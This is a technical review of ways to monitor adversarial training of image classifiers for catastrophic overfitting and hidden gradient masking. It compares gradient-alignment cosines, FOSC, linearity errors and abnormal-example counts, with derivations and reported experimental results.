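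A second signal could help during training if it fails on different networks from the first. Agreement between the FGSM and PGD attack directions had almost vanished in the checkpoint that scored 43.2%, so measuring it would have exposed that checkpoint, but the agreement looked normal in the run that scored 59.2%.

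## Agreement between input gradients

FGSM computes the input gradient once and then perturbs the input as if that gradient were the same throughout the allowed region. A developer can test this assumption by computing the gradient at a second point and taking the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite.

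The gradients should disagree before FGSM and PGD accuracy separate, or at least no later. If the gradient were the same everywhere in the region, PGD would follow the same signs at every step and finish at the same perturbation as FGSM, so a network that resisted FGSM would also resist PGD. Some disagreement is therefore necessary for catastrophic overfitting, but we can't tell from this argument how long before the collapse it appears, or how often it appears in healthy runs.

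### Three cosines

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, compared the gradient at a clean image x with the gradient at a random point in the allowed region:

$$\text{GradAlign measure} = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x),\ \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

Each entry of the noise η is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, and the average is over images and noise draws. GradAlign is also the name of a training method that penalises low values of this measure.

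PertAlign, which *SORA* introduced, compares the gradients before and after the attack's own step. If x′ is the point where the attack starts and δ is the step, then

$$\text{PertAlign} = \cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x'),\ \nabla_x \ell(x'+\delta)\big)$$

The attack-direction cosine compares two finished perturbations instead of two gradients:

$$\text{attack-direction cosine} = \cos(\delta_{\text{FGSM}},\ \delta_{\text{PGD}})$$

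Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the cosine between the two attacks' perturbations moved very closely with the GradAlign measure, and Pan later measured it at much shorter intervals. If both attacks push every pixel to the edge of its range, the cosine is 1 − 2q, where q is the share of pixels they push in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.8 means that the attacks disagree on 10% of the pixels, and a cosine of zero means that they disagree on half, as two random perturbations would.

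GradAlign is usually higher than PertAlign in a healthy network because random noise seldom points in the directions in which the loss curves most, whereas an attack tends to. The noise is also smaller, with a typical size per pixel of ε/√3, or about 58% of a full FGSM step. In *SORA*'s comparison, the gap between the two measures disappeared during the collapse, which suggests that the loss had become strongly curved in almost every direction.

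### The extra computation

Measured against the two forward and backward passes per image that FGSM training takes, monitoring a full training batch adds roughly the following:

| Signal | Extra gradients per image | Added cost, every batch | Added cost, every 50 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign measure | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| PertAlign | 0 | close to 0% | close to 0% |
| Attack-direction cosine with PGD-10 | 10 | 500% | 10% |

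PertAlign adds little computation to single-step training, which already does almost all the required work. The attack computes the gradient at x′ to choose its step. The weight update then runs a backward pass on the attacked image x′ + δ, which normally stops at the first layer's weights but can continue to the image to give the second gradient. Both gradients are computed with the same weights, because the update happens only after the backward pass. The only other step is to compute the cosine between the two gradients for each image.

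The attack-direction cosine saves no computation compared with measuring robust accuracy, because it requires a PGD attack. After that attack, a single forward pass gives the PGD accuracy on the same images.

Training with GradAlign is slow because its penalty requires differentiating through the gradient itself, a procedure called double backpropagation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that GradAlign training takes about three times as long as FGSM training, and Pan and Yao measured about 94 minutes against 33 on CIFAR-10. Monitoring gradient alignment without adding the penalty doesn't require double backpropagation.

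### How PertAlign depends on curvature

*SORA* contains a lemma that relates PertAlign to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the start of the step, v the direction of the step and α its size. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the gradient changes as the image moves. For a small step, the new gradient is

$$g' \approx g + \alpha H v$$

Dividing by the length of g leaves the angle unchanged. With ĝ = g/‖g‖ and h = Hv/‖g‖, this gives

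$$\frac{g'}{\|g\|} \approx \hat{g} + \alpha h$$

The next step is to split h into a part along the gradient, aĝ, and a part at right angles to it, h⊥g:

$$\frac{g'}{\|g\|} \approx (1 + \alpha a)\,\hat{g} + \alpha h_{\perp g}$$

The cosine between g and g′ is the component along ĝ divided by the total length, which follows from Pythagoras' theorem:

$$\text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{1+\alpha a}{\sqrt{(1+\alpha a)^2 + \alpha^2 \|h_{\perp g}\|^2}}$$

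As long as 1 + αa is positive, one can divide top and bottom by it. The result has the form 1/√(1+t), with t = α²‖h⊥g‖²/(1+αa)². For small t this is approximately 1 − t/2, and for small α the factor (1+αa)² is close to 1. Therefore

$$1 - \text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\|h_{\perp g}\|^2$$

*SORA* derives the same formula by expanding the cosine's numerator and denominator separately. The formula holds for any step direction, and small random noise at the starting point doesn't affect it. Doubling the step size roughly quadruples the misalignment.

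If g = (1, 0) and Hv = (0, 2), the gradient changes only perpendicular to g. With α = 0.1, the new gradient is (1, 0.2) and its cosine with g is 1/√1.04, or 0.981. The lemma gives 1 − 0.005 × 4 = 0.98. With α = 1, the new gradient is (1, 2) and the cosine is 0.447, but the lemma gives −1.

The lemma therefore describes the start of a decline in PertAlign better than the collapse. If the gradient's change is perpendicular to the original gradient, the lemma's approximation is accurate to within about 0.01 at a cosine of 0.91, but not once the cosine is close to zero. Many real networks also don't fully satisfy the assumption that the loss curves smoothly, because they use ReLU units, which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero. The gradient can jump when a step switches a unit on or off, and the Hessian at the starting point doesn't capture such jumps. The geometric argument still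 works if αHv is replaced by the actual change in the gradient, but then PertAlign measures the total change over the step rather than the curvature at one point.

### Curvature along the gradient

The lemma contains only the sideways part of the change, so PertAlign can stay at 1 while the loss curves a great deal. Suppose that moving a distance α in the attack direction changes the loss by

$$L(\alpha) = \alpha - \alpha^2$$

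The slope after the step is 1 − 2α. In one dimension, the cosine is 1 if the slope has kept its sign and −1 if it has changed sign.

| Step size α | Increase in loss | Slope after the step | PertAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | −1.0 | −1 |

At α = 0.4, the slope has lost 80% of its original value, but PertAlign is unchanged. PertAlign flips to −1 as soon as the step passes the peak at α = 0.5. An image has thousands of dimensions, so the curvature is unlikely to lie exactly along the gradient, and PertAlign would probably fall somewhat before such a reversal. The decline could still be much smaller than the curvature would suggest.

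A related quantity registers this kind of curvature. If p is the sign of the first gradient, *SORA* computes

$$\frac{p^{T} g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. This is the slope along the attack direction after the step, divided by the slope before it. In the example it equals the third column of the table, so it has already fallen to 0.2 at α = 0.4. It uses the same two gradients as PertAlign and therefore takes no more computation. *SORA* uses it to choose step sizes during training, but a developer could also record it as a warning signal.

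The cosine can also fall when FGSM is working perfectly. Suppose an image has two pixels and the gradient changes from (1, 0.1) to (0.1, 1) over the step. The cosine is only 0.20, but if both entries stay positive throughout the region, the loss keeps rising as either pixel increases, and FGSM finds the worst perturbation. FGSM depends on the signs of the gradient's entries, while GradAlign and PertAlign also respond to their relative sizes. A low value is therefore a reason to check robust accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the network has lost it.

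### Why a shorter step helps

Wong and colleagues attributed catastrophic overfitting to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD-10 but setting every pixel of the final perturbation to +ε or −ε, so that the network trained only on the kind of extreme perturbations FGSM produces. It reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, averaged over five seeds. Variety was therefore not essential to avoid catastrophic overfitting, at least when the perturbation was computed with several gradient steps.

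They proposed instead that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. After a random start and a step of size α, clipping returns some pixels to the edge, while others stop inside the region. In d dimensions, the typical length of the result is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

For the step of 10/255 that Wong and colleagues recommended for ε = 8/255, this is about the length of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with the 7/255 step and no random start. With early stopping, the network reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with the full step of 8/255.

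This result fits the lemma. Misalignment grows with the square of the step, so if curvature stays the same, cutting the step from 8/255 to 7/255 reduces misalignment by about 23%. PertAlign values are therefore not directly comparable between runs with different step sizes. The run with the shorter step can have a higher PertAlign even if its loss is just as curved.

### The fall in one epoch

Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 through 30 epochs of FGSM training at ε = 8/255. The network collapsed around epoch 23, when its accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% and its accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The GradAlign measure fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, and the attack-direction cosine fell at the same time.

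They describe the fall in alignment as concurrent with the collapse, so on their evidence the GradAlign measure is a coincident signal. But measurements an epoch apart can't show which came first. *SORA* followed one FGSM run batch by batch, and both the GradAlign measure and PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated.

In the longer record, a developer who checked this measure or the losses at the end of each epoch would have had little reason to stop training before the collapse. The measure was about 0.85 in the untrained network and 0.95 shortly before the collapse, so it was not drifting steadily towards zero. Until the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM.

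Gradient alignment also varies among healthy runs, which makes it harder to choose a threshold. In PGD training on CIFAR-10 and in FGSM training on ImageNet at ε = 2/255 and 4/255, the GradAlign measure declined gradually over many epochs without a collapse, so a fixed threshold set too high would eventually raise a false alarm. The normal level also seems to depend on the data, since *SORA* reports lower average PertAlign values on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, than on CIFAR-10. An alarm based on a sharp drop from a run's own recent level would handle both problems better than a fixed threshold.

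### The same collapse in a tiny network

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same pattern in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer of four filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies to every patch of the image. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 10/255. Around epoch 6, PGD accuracy and the GradAlign measure dropped together, and the PGD loss grew about tenfold while the FGSM loss fell.

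One of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. The filter and the weights on its output had also grown much larger than the others. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, the GradAlign measure rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

The mathematics for a network with only one filter explains how noise can have such a large effect. Let A_i be 1 if the filter is active on patch i of the clean image and 0 otherwise, let B_i be the same for the noisy image, and let u_i be the weight that the network gives to the filter's output there. The cosine between the two gradients is

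$$\frac{\sum_i u_i^2 A_i B_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2 A_i}\ \sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2 B_i}}$$

Suppose there are 100 patches with equal weights. The filter is active on two of them in the clean image and on 50 after the noise is added, including the original two. The cosine between the two input gradients is 2/√(2 × 50) = 0.2. It is low because 48 of the 50 patches that contribute to the new gradient contributed nothing to the old one, even though the noise didn't switch any patches off.

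This also helps explain why the collapse comes late. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a randomly initialised network of this kind has a GradAlign measure of at least 0.5 when it has many filters and patches, and that the value is close to 1 for small perturbations. FGSM is therefore an effective attack at first, and becomes ineffective only if the network learns weights that make it so. They could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks, so we can't monitor a deep network simply by looking for an edge detector.

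### The decline before the collapse

Pan gives the best evidence that gradient agreement can fall before robust accuracy does. He measured the attack-direction cosine every 50 batches in three FGSM runs with different seeds, all of which collapsed. The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches, and PGD-10 accuracy fell only afterwards. If the attacks changed every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, the share of pixels they changed in opposite directions rose from about 10% to 34%.

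At 383 batches per epoch, the decline lasted between 0.5 and 0.8 of an epoch. If it begins at a random point in an epoch, measuring at the end of each epoch has a 52–78% chance of producing a measurement during the decline. Some of those measurements would come too early in the decline for the cosine to look abnormal.

Frequent measurements leave some time to act, but less than the full length of the decline. Suppose the cosine falls at a steady rate and the alarm threshold is 0.6. The cosine crosses the threshold after 40% of the decline, which leaves 120–180 batches. Measuring every 50 batches and waiting for two low readings in a row takes 50–100 of those. The developer then has roughly 20–130 batches before PGD accuracy starts to fall. That is enough for an automatic response, such as saving the weights or changing the attack, but hardly enough for a person to inspect the run.

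Another of Pan's measurements is hard to reconcile with this slow decline. He saved checkpoints every 100 batches in a collapsing FGSM run. At the last healthy checkpoint, PGD-10 accuracy was 44% and the cosine was 0.82. At the next one, accuracy was 11% and the cosine was 0.00. Since the main fall in accuracy takes about 75 batches, a cosine decline lasting at least 200 batches should have been nearly complete at the last healthy checkpoint, but the cosine was still normal there.

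Smoothing may account for part of the difference. Pan smoothed the curves for the three seeds, and averaging neighbouring readings makes a sudden fall look more gradual. If the average includes later readings, the fall also appears to begin before a developer could have detected it. The runs may also have differed. Pan notes that adding measurements during training changes the sequence of random numbers and can change which seeds collapse. The lead of 200–300 batches is therefore better treated as an upper estimate until someone reproduces it from unsmoothed readings with a threshold fixed in advance.

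These runs also provide little evidence about false alarms, because all three collapsed. The closest comparison to a healthy network is the running average of the weights in the run with paired checkpoints. Its cosine stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 while the current weights collapsed. But averaging removes much of the fluctuation in the weights, so the cosine of an ordinary healthy network probably varies more. Pan also reports that the cosine becomes more variable before the collapse, which could make a single low reading harder to interpret.

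About 16% of the validation images that the network initially classified correctly under attack lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. The network had tended to classify these images by a small margin. Pan grouped the images by that margin to look at the most vulnerable ones separately, but the alarm came no earlier than with the average over all images.

The cosine can also fail to reveal a collapse. In the collapsed run that still scored 59.2% under PGD-10 on the validation images, the cosine was 0.854, slightly higher than in healthy networks. A high cosine shows that FGSM and PGD use similar directions, but those directions can be poor. Both attacks follow the input gradient, so anything that makes the gradient misleading in the same way at every step can make both fail.

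The measurement may be more useful for rejecting bad checkpoints than for giving early warning. Pan suggests multiplying each checkpoint's PGD-10 score by its cosine before choosing the best one. The collapsed checkpoint that scored 43.2% had a cosine of 0.055, so its adjusted score would be 2.4%. A healthy checkpoint with a PGD-10 score of 45% and a cosine of 0.8 would have an adjusted score of 36%. The adjustment requires little extra computation if the developer already runs PGD-10 on the validation images every epoch.

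### The distortion of a two-step attack

Frank–Wolfe attacks provide a measure of agreement that uses only the signs of the gradients. Frank–Wolfe is a method for optimising within a bounded region. At each step it picks the extreme point that looks best according to the current gradient, then moves part of the way towards it. Under the ℓ∞ bound, the extreme points are the perturbations that change every pixel by +ε or −ε.

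Let s₀ be the signs of the gradient at the clean image and s₁ the signs after the first step. If the attack gives the two steps equal weight, the final perturbation is

$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(s_0 + s_1)$$

A pixel whose sign stays the same changes by the full ε, while a pixel whose sign flips returns to its original value. The distortion is the length of δ divided by ε√d, the greatest length that the bound allows. If a share q of the signs flip and β is the angle between s₀ and s₁,

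$$\text{distortion} = \sqrt{1-q} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\cos\beta}{2}}$$

The distortion is 1 if no signs flip, 0.95 if 10% flip and 0.71 if half do. Other weightings change these values but not the principle. When the gradient changes from (1, 0.1) to (0.1, 1) in the two-pixel example, the distortion stays at 1, so it would not raise the false alarm that PertAlign would.

The first Frank–Wolfe step reaches the same point as a plain FGSM attack. In FGSM training without a random start, the distortion therefore depends on the same two gradients as PertAlign, and a developer can calculate it with almost no extra computation. With a random start, the training gradients are taken at different points, so an exact calculation needs a separate two-step attack.

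In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10 that collapsed, the distortion and the GradAlign measure, both computed on a random sample of 1,024 validation images, clearly separated the epochs before the collapse from those after it. During the transition, the most common distortion value shifted gradually, while the GradAlign values spread over a wider range. The GradAlign measure separated the epochs slightly more clearly overall, but a gradual shift in distortion could be easier to turn into an early alarm.

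This evidence comes from one run measured at epoch intervals, so it can't establish a lead time in batches. The distortion also declined gradually in runs where the number of attack steps increased during training, which are much less prone to collapse. An alarm would have to distinguish that normal decline from the faster one before a collapse.

### Hidden failures in TRADES

Multi-step training can also produce a network whose gradients mislead PGD. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports this in TRADES, which adds two losses. The first is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second is β times the largest difference a multi-step attack can create between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked versions of an image. A larger β puts more emphasis on robustness.

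On CIFAR-100, runs with identical settings and different random seeds could end very differently:

| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network does better than the stable one on clean images and under PGD-10, but is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, breaks the unstable network far more often than PGD-10 does, which is a sign of gradient masking.

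Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy exceeded its Square accuracy by at least eight points. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven of ten at 256, and none at 512. With β = 6, one of ten was unstable at 128 and none at the larger sizes. With β = 1, every run was unstable at all three batch sizes. Because the frequency of failure varies so much between settings, a false-alarm rate measured in one may not carry over to another.

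They monitored two gradient-based quantities. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) measures how much further an attack could raise the loss if the gradient at its final point held throughout the region. Under the ℓ∞ bound, with δ_k the perturbation after k steps and g_k the gradient there, it works out as

$$\text{FOSC} = \epsilon\,\|g_k\|_1 - \delta_k^{T} g_k$$

FOSC is zero if the attack has moved every pixel to the edge of its allowed range in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. If ε = 1, the gradient is (3, 1) and the perturbation is (1, −1), then FOSC is 4 − 2 = 2, because the second pixel is at the wrong edge. A high value means the attack has not converged. Unlike cosine similarity, FOSC also grows when the gradient gets larger, even if its direction stays the same.

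Step-wise gradient cosine similarity (SGCS) removes the effect of gradient size. It takes the signs of the gradient at each step of an attack, computes the cosine between every pair of steps, and averages the results. For a two-step attack, this is the same kind of cosine that determines Frank–Wolfe distortion. A low SGCS means the attack keeps changing direction.

In an unstable run, FOSC and SGCS both changed sharply within the same epoch, while PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images fluctuated only slightly. The two measures therefore showed a failure that the usual measure of robust accuracy did not. They also need little extra computation when the developer already runs PGD-10 every epoch, because SGCS uses gradients the attack has already computed and FOSC needs only one more gradient, at the final point.

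The experiment doesn't establish a lead time for FOSC, because Li and colleagues use the rise in FOSC to identify when the instability starts. A test of lead time would run Square on a fixed set of images at frequent checkpoints and use the results to date the loss of robustness.

Li and colleagues also examined the 195 batches of epoch 102 in the unstable run, the epoch in which FOSC began to rise. In several batches, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights became much larger. The part from the robustness term spiked at the same time, while the part from the clean loss stayed fairly steady. The cosine between the weight gradients before and after an update also fell sharply in those batches. These changes suggest that the robustness term caused the instability, but FOSC measured once per epoch is too coarse to show which came first.

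Another sign appeared in training accuracy. As FOSC rose, the gap between accuracy on clean and attacked training images suddenly narrowed, and in some epochs the network was more accurate on the attacked images. A developer can get this comparison from the training log with almost no extra work. Since an attack should make classification harder, higher accuracy on attacked images is a strong reason to test the network with Square.

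Some unstable runs recovered without intervention. In these runs, FOSC returned almost to zero within an epoch, clean training accuracy dipped slightly, and the weight gradients became smaller in the next epoch. Stopping a run at the first alarm would therefore discard some networks that were about to recover. Saving a checkpoint and running a stronger evaluation is a safer first response.

### Robust overfitting

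Gradient agreement is a less promising signal for robust overfitting, which develops slowly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks for up to 200 epochs with FGSM and the GradAlign penalty, which keeps the gradients aligned. The networks never suffered catastrophic overfitting, but training for more than 30 epochs made them slightly less robust on test images. They concluded that catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting are distinct and need separate remedies.

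A high GradAlign measure therefore can't rule out robust overfitting, because FGSM can be an accurate attack on both training and test images while the network gets worse on the test images. A gradual fall in alignment is not clear evidence of robust overfitting either, because it also occurs in the 30-epoch PGD run that served as the healthy comparison for FGSM. Testing whether the rate of decline gives any warning would require tracking the cosine on held-out images through a 200-epoch PGD run and checking whether the rate changes before robust accuracy peaks.

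## Departure of the loss from a straight line

FGSM assumes that the loss rises at its initial rate along the whole step. A developer can test this indirectly with gradient cosines, which show whether the gradient changes direction, or directly by computing the loss or the network's prediction at a few points along the step. Each point requires only a forward pass, and the result shows whether the attack has made the image harder to classify.

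### When the step goes too far

Suppose that the attack changes each pixel by α in the direction p, the sign of the input gradient g. For a smooth loss with Hessian H, the loss after the step is approximately

$$L(\alpha) \approx L(0) + \alpha\|g\|_1 + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,p^T H p$$

The middle term is the steady rise that FGSM relies on, and the last term is the effect of curvature. If pᵀHp is positive, the loss rises faster than FGSM assumes, so the full step is still the best one in that direction. If pᵀHp is negative, the loss reaches a peak at

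$$\alpha^* = \frac{\|g\|_1}{|p^T H p|}$$

A step longer than α* overshoots, so a shorter step would have been a stronger attack. At 2α* the loss returns to its starting value, and any longer step makes the image easier for the network to classify than it was before the attack.

The slope after the step, divided by the slope before it, is 1 − α/α*. For a fixed step size, this ratio falls as the curvature grows. It reaches 0 when the step begins to overshoot and −1 when the step no longer raises the loss. The curvature has to double for the ratio to fall from 0 to −1. A signal that appears only when the attack lowers the loss should therefore come later than one that responds to curvature.

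Overshooting can make the problem worse because the network trains only on the image at the end of the step. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2020) attribute catastrophic overfitting to the perturbation's fixed length, not its direction. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) similarly argues that training using FGSM with a random start and a large step may lower the loss near the edge of the allowed region while the loss inside rises.

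Kim and colleagues measure the shortfall from a straight line as

$$\gamma = \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \epsilon\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1$$

where δ is the full FGSM step. For a linear loss γ is zero, and for a loss that bends downwards it is negative. On the curve x − x², a step from 0 to 1 should raise the loss by 1 but leaves it unchanged, so γ = −1. FGSM training without a random start already computes every term, so monitoring γ adds almost no computation.

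In a 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run of FGSM with a random start, the average of γ over all 50,000 training images became negative when the network collapsed. Kim and colleagues plotted this average by epoch, which is too coarse to show whether γ changed before the collapse. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also links linear-approximation error to catastrophic overfitting, but its argument is theoretical and doesn't show which comes first either.

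### Abnormal adversarial examples

Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, count the training images for which the attack has backfired. With η as the random start and δ as the attack step, an adversarial example is abnormal if

$$\ell(x+\eta) > \ell(x+\eta+\delta)$$

A very small step along the sign of the gradient raises a smooth loss, so the loss must have risen and then fallen on the way to an abnormal example. Some shorter step would therefore have been a stronger attack. Counting abnormal examples takes almost no extra computation, because training already evaluates the loss at the start and end of the step. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, an epoch took 11.2 seconds even with a penalty on abnormal examples added, compared with 11.0 seconds for ordinary FGSM training.

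*SORA* defines abnormal examples slightly differently, as those with a lower loss than the clean image. Random noise alone can raise or lower the loss, so some images may meet only one of the two definitions.

The main evidence on timing comes from one of Lin and colleagues' runs, in which they trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a random start at ε = 16/255. The network collapsed in epoch 9. They compared three quantities with their values before the collapse:

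| Quantity | Epoch 9 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of abnormal examples | 19 times higher | 66 times higher |
| Average fall in loss on abnormal examples | 17 times larger | 43 times larger |
| Change in the network's outputs on abnormal examples | 13 times larger | 62 times larger |

A few abnormal examples were present before the collapse, and at epoch 8 the loss curved more around them than around ordinary examples. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network was already slightly distorted and that training on the abnormal examples distorted it further. Leaving these examples out of training delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, which supports part of this explanation.

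These examples were rare before the collapse. If the counts cover the 50,000 training images, the number in epoch 10 was at most 50,000, so the earlier number was at most about 760 per epoch. That is 1.5% of the images, or about two in a batch of 128.

The 19-fold increase in epoch 9 may reflect either an intermediate stage that a developer could have caught or a sudden jump within the epoch. If the figures are totals for each epoch, a jump from the old level to the epoch 10 level about 72% of the way through epoch 9 would produce the same increase.

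In Lin and colleagues' batch-by-batch record, robust accuracy fell from its peak to almost zero within 18 batches, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70. On this evidence, the number jumps suddenly during the collapse, which makes it a coincident signal. A few abnormal examples exist earlier, but the record doesn't show their number rising before the collapse in a way that could trigger an alarm.

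A developer also cannot treat the presence of abnormal examples as a warning, because Lin and colleagues found them in multi-step training too, which rarely collapses. In a run that the penalty kept robust, the number of abnormal examples in epoch 9 was 29 times smaller than in the collapsing run. That is about two-thirds of the collapsing run's count before it collapsed, so the two levels are too close to tell in advance which run will collapse.

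A network can also lose robustness before its examples become abnormal. Suppose the loss on an image is 0.4 at the start of the step, 2.4 halfway along and 0.6 at the end. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a value below 0.69 means that the network gives the correct class a probability above 50%, so it classifies the image correctly at both ends. A value above 2.30 means a probability below 10%, so with ten classes the network must misclassify the image at the halfway point. PGD can find that point, but the example still counts as normal because the full step raised the loss slightly.

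### The linear-interpolation error

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, test linearity without computing a gradient. Their method, ELLE, picks two random points x_a and x_b in the allowed region around an image, and a third point x_c on the line between them:

$$x_c = (1-\alpha)x_a + \alpha x_b$$

Here α is a random number between 0 and 1. If the loss is linear, its value at x_c is the same weighted average of its values at the other two points. The error is the difference:

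$$E = \big|\ell(x_c) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a) - \alpha\,\ell(x_b)\big|$$

The formal definition averages this error over many random choices. In training, ELLE uses one choice per image and squares the error.

In the earlier example L(x) = x − x², with x_a = 0, x_b = 1 and α = 1/2, the loss is 0 at both ends, so a straight line would give 0 at the midpoint. The actual value is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the error is 0.25 and the squared error is 0.25² = 0.0625.

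Other choices on the same curve give

$$E = \alpha(1-\alpha)(x_a - x_b)^2$$

so the error is smaller when the two outer points are close together or when x_c is near one of them. With all the choices random, the average error is 1/36, or about 0.028, only a ninth of the value at the midpoint of the whole interval. A single draw is therefore a noisy measurement, though averaging over a batch removes much of the noise.

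For a smooth loss in many dimensions, Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove that the error is approximately α(1 − α)/2 times the size of the second derivative along x_a − x_b. The error therefore includes curvature along the gradient, which PertAlign can fail to detect. The calculation also works for ReLU networks, whose loss has kinks instead of a well-defined curvature.

The error has two disadvantages as a warning. It is an absolute value, so an upward bend, which doesn't make FGSM overshoot, raises it as much as a downward one. Keeping the sign would avoid this without extra computation. The two outer points are also random, so the error measures curvature in random directions, whereas γ measures it along the attack.

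ELLE adds three forward passes per image. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that the penalty raised total training time by 24%, from 5.06 minutes with FGSM alone to 6.29 minutes. Monitoring the linear approximation error without training on it should add less time.

In their 30-epoch FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the error and gradient misalignment both jumped when accuracy against PGD-20 dropped. They describe the error as a good detector of catastrophic overfitting, which fits the plots. But the plots have only one value per epoch, so they can't show that the error rose before accuracy fell.

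Choosing a threshold is difficult because the normal level varies. During the first 15 epochs, the FGSM network's error was about ten times that of a network trained with the ELLE penalty, although neither had collapsed. The normal level also depends on the size of the allowed perturbation, ε. If the curvature stays the same, doubling ε multiplies the error by four and the squared error by 16. *SORA* reports values as high as 10²⁰ for Wide ResNets, large enough to cause numerical overflow during training, so it is better to record the logarithm.

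One version of the method, ELLE-A, switches on the penalty when a batch's squared error is more than two standard deviations above the mean of all earlier batches in the run. If the errors in a healthy run followed a stable normal distribution, about 2.3% of batches would exceed this limit, or about nine false alarms per epoch of 391 batches. The real rate depends on how skewed the errors are and how they drift, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues don't report it. The rule may be reasonable for briefly adding a penalty, but it would be too sensitive for deciding when to stop a run.

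A loss of linearity may not always lead to a collapse in robustness. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concludes from experiments with a simple network that high local linearity may be enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting but isn't necessary. If that holds for larger networks, some runs will trigger a linearity warning but stay robust.

### Accuracy at shorter distances

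Another test is to check the network's predictions at different distances along the attack direction. In a healthy network, a longer FGSM step should cause more misclassifications. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that after a collapse, small perturbations cause more errors than large ones. It suggests that the network has formed a new decision boundary around the perturbed images it was trained on, so it classifies those correctly but misclassifies others nearby.

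Kim and colleagues turned this into a number they call distortion. They take the images that the network classifies correctly both without any perturbation and after the full FGSM step. Distortion is the share of those images that it misclassifies somewhere in between:

$$d = \frac{|S_D \cap S_N|}{|S_N|}$$

S_N is the set of images that are classified correctly at both ends, and S_D is the set with at least one error at an intermediate distance. If 80 of 100 images are correct at both ends and 20 of those 80 are misclassified at some intermediate distance, the distortion is 20/80, or 25%.

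They checked 100 points along the step for each image. If a forward pass takes half as long as a forward and backward pass together, this takes about five times as much computation as a PGD-10 attack. Checking three or four points would take much less computation but could miss a narrow region of errors.

Kim and colleagues recorded distortion through 200 epochs of FGSM training with a random start on CIFAR-10. Distortion first appeared at epoch 22, when PGD-7 accuracy on the training batches fell sharply. Around epoch 45, the distortion disappeared and the network recovered its robustness. After about epoch 72, the distortion returned and the network lost its robustness for the rest of training. Batch-by-batch measurements from epoch 71 show PGD-7 accuracy starting to fall rapidly after 240 batches, with distortion rising as it fell.

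The measure gave no obvious false alarms in these experiments. Distortion stayed at zero for all 200 epochs in networks trained with two-step PGD, with TRADES, and with a single-step method that adjusts the length of each perturbation. Two-step PGD training also produced no distortion on Tiny-ImageNet, where FGSM training with a random start collapsed after epoch 49.

Distortion, as Kim and colleagues define it, can't give much advance warning, because every image it counts already has an allowed perturbation that fools the network. True robust accuracy has therefore fallen by the time distortion rises. Distortion could still rise before measured robust accuracy falls if the monitoring attack is too weak to find those perturbations.

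*SORA* plots the same failure over a wider range of step sizes, using the FGSM accuracy of a collapsed network trained at ε = 8/255. The range includes negative steps, which move the image against the gradient and should make it easier to classify. Accuracy drops sharply at 2/255 and −6/255 but is unexpectedly high at 6/255 and −2/255. *SORA* calls this epsilon overfitting, because the network does well at some perturbation sizes and badly at others.

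A developer could monitor this by comparing accuracy at a quarter of the FGSM step with accuracy at the full step. Both use the same gradient, so the shorter step needs only one more forward pass. Accuracy should never be clearly lower at the shorter step, so an alarm could go off when it is. As with distortion, this would probably happen during the collapse, not before it.

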